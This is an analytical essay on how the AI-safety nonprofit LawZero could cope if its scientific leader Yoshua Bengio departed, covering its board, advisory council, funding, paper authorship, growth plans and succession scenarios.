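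Either man could supervise the researchers as soon as Bengio left, but revising the theory would be harder. Serban co-wrote the non-technical overview of Scientist AI, but Oliver Richardson and Damiano Fornasiere have worked on more of the papers, and neither is a director. LawZero hasn't said how the two directors divide their work or which of them would stand in for Bengio.

Many of the researchers also have connections to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. People who have known him for years are more likely to understand his reasons for a decision, which would help a successor. They may also be slower to contradict him. The research on startups suggests that a founder's long-standing colleagues are the most likely to leave when the founder does.

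LawZero's job advertisement *Director, Evaluations* describes a team that will check every claim about the system's abilities and safety while staying independent of the main research. It is unclear whether anyone has taken the job. Such a team could tell a new scientific director whether the method was working, which would be hard to learn from colleagues who had spent years on it.

### The board, the council and Mila

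LawZero (2026) announced its board on 15 January 2026, seven months after the launch. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members were Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. LawZero's *Team* lists only four directors besides Bengio, so the board may have shrunk since.

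LawZero calls its board independent. Bengio has a seat but is not the chair, and the other members could overrule him if the board decides by simple majority. Pisano, another member, heads Bengio's old institute, but the two of them would be a minority.

A more practical weakness is that Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board. The other members are well qualified to choose an executive director but would need outside advice to choose a scientific director. The team page lists several people who could give it, including the heads of METR and Transluce, which both study how AI models behave, and the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute.

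The Global Advisory Council, made up of former prime ministers Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand, could replace part of Bengio's access to governments. Ardern co-founded the Christchurch Call, which brought more than 50 countries together with technology companies to remove violent extremist material from the internet. Harari, whose books have sold over 50 million copies, could speak to a wide public. However, none of the three could tell a minister whether the mathematics is right. The council also may not have much time to give, since LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) describes its posts as voluntary and unpaid.

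LawZero calls Mila its operating partner but doesn't say what the partnership covers. Mila could at least supply recruits, and perhaps lend a professor as interim scientific director. Mila went through a similar change when Bengio stepped down as its scientific director in March 2025, but it was more than 30 years old by then, and he stayed on as an adviser.

### What the published rules leave out

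LawZero does not appear to have published its by-laws. In a Canadian nonprofit corporation, the members elect the directors, and the directors appoint the officers unless the by-laws provide otherwise. The board therefore probably appoints the scientific director, but outsiders can't tell whether Bengio could veto its choice or who the members are. If he were one of only three members, for example, he would have far more influence over the board than his single vote on it gives him.

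LawZero has not publicly named a successor or a deputy, or announced an end date for Bengio's post. ARIA's Programme Directors, by contrast, know their end dates when they start. The board's stated priorities for its first year were fundraising, computing and a larger international presence. The board may have a confidential succession plan, as many boards do. Egon Zehnder, a recruitment firm that also advises companies on replacing their leaders, helped LawZero set up its governance, so the subject has probably come up.

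Neither LawZero's C$300 million agreement with Canada and Germany nor its contracts with private donors seem to be public, so it is unclear whether any funder could withdraw if Bengio left. The governments promised "up to" that amount, which may mean they will pay in stages and could reconsider.

Both governments would have reasons to continue without Bengio. The Logic reported that Canada's AI strategy proposes treating the country's makers of large general-purpose models as "strategic assets", and names LawZero as an example. The September agreement also includes a computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin, which both governments would presumably want to keep.

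### Who wrote the papers

LawZero has presented at least four papers as its own research. LawZero's *Research* lists three of them, and the fourth is the safety case of July 2026:

| Paper | First author | Bengio's place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 plan for Scientist AI | Bengio | First of 13 |
| Non-technical overview | Fornasiere | Last of 5 |
| Study of tampering with models' internal signals | Fornasiere | Fifth of 6 |
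| Safety case | Bengio | First |

Bengio is an author of all four papers, so none shows what his colleagues can do without him. The 2025 plan lists its authors alphabetically, which would put him first however much he had written. The safety case is better evidence of his role, because LawZero says that he led the team behind it. In the tampering study, he and Richardson share a symbol that usually marks joint supervisors, which suggests that Fornasiere and two other researchers did most of the work.

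Four papers are too few to measure dependence well. Even if LawZero's staff wrote one paper in four without Bengio, there would be a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that his name appeared on all of the first four. Heads of laboratories are also often listed as authors on papers to which they contributed mainly advice, and the count omits anything that LawZero's researchers wrote with other institutions. A paper in which his colleagues changed the design themselves would be much stronger evidence of independence, for instance if it supplied the finished method for relabelling training data that the safety case still lacks.

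### Plans to grow

By February 2026 LawZero had about 30 employees and planned to have more than 100 within a year. Evan Solomon gave a figure of more than 200 that same month, which may refer to a longer period. That summer LawZero advertised for a recruiter to help a "rapidly expanding organization" (*Technical Recruiter*). No later headcount seems to be public.

If LawZero grows from 30 people to 100, at least 70 of them will have joined after Bengio and his colleagues worked out the original plan. There would be more candidates to succeed him, but a smaller share of the staff would know why he had preferred one approach to another. The Berlin office may help prepare a successor, because researchers there will need someone who can settle scientific questions without Bengio present. That person would gain experience that nobody can get by working as his assistant.

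### Leaving after a test, or before one

How much LawZero would still need Bengio depends heavily on whether outsiders have tested his method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so an outside test is unlikely before then.

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a Scientist AI guardrail on thousands of dangerous actions, and it blocks far more of them than an ordinary language model does in the same job, without blocking more harmless actions. If Bengio then left in 2028, LawZero would depend much less on his reputation, because donors and recruits could judge the result for themselves. It would also need fewer of his ideas about the guardrail, because the code and the records of failed attempts would preserve many choices that only a few people can explain today.

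If the guardrail succeeded, LawZero would still need Bengio for the agentic version, because that success would show little about an agent that searches through thousands of plans. LawZero would also still need him as a public advocate, although a successor would at least have a working product to talk about. Changing course might become harder than it is now, because a new director would need unusual confidence to abandon a method that had passed its test, even if AI agents later learned to get around it.

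Suppose Bengio leaves early in 2027, before any such test. Ramadori would keep the organisation running, and for some months little would seem to have changed. Suppose the researchers then finish their first guardrail, and in a trial it misses 30 out of 100 dangerous actions. They may have trained it too little or relabelled the data badly, or what it classes as harmful may have drifted from what we do. More computing power might fix insufficient training, but drift could mean that one of the safety case's assumptions is false, which more computing power would not fix. If the senior researchers disagreed about the cause, the board would have no AI researcher of its own to judge between them.

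Without Bengio, LawZero would also have lost its best means of persuading donors before it had a result to show them. Some might take his departure as a sign that he no longer believed in the method, unless he had an obvious reason such as ill health. In 2025 Bengio expected the first donations to last about 18 months. The government money makes a sudden closure much less likely, but it would also let LawZero spend years on an untested plan that none of the remaining people had the standing to abandon.

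### Is it too early to plan for his absence?

LawZero is 18 months old and differs from other small laboratories mainly in having Bengio. One can reasonably argue that a young research organisation should depend on its best scientist. Preparing a successor would take his time away from the method, which may already be late. If he had to share scientific decisions with a deputy who understood the problem less well, they might settle on a compromise that tested neither person's ideas properly. Naming a successor now would also mean choosing before the candidates had shown what they could do, and those passed over might leave.

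The strength of this argument depends on how much a preparation would delay the research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bengio leaves within two years, and that an unprepared departure would set the research back by 12 months. The expected delay is then 1.2 months. Preparations that halved the setback would save an average of 0.6 months, or about 18 days, so they would be worthwhile if they delayed the research by less than that. Bengio might need a week to write down why he and his colleagues rejected other designs, and the board could name an acting scientific director in an afternoon. Sharing every decision with a deputy for two years would probably delay the research by far more than 18 days. It could still be justified if his departure would otherwise end the programme, because the expected loss would then be much larger.

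Other preparations may require almost no sacrifice. When Fornasiere leads a paper, Bengio has more time for his own work, and LawZero learns how far another of its scientists can develop the idea.
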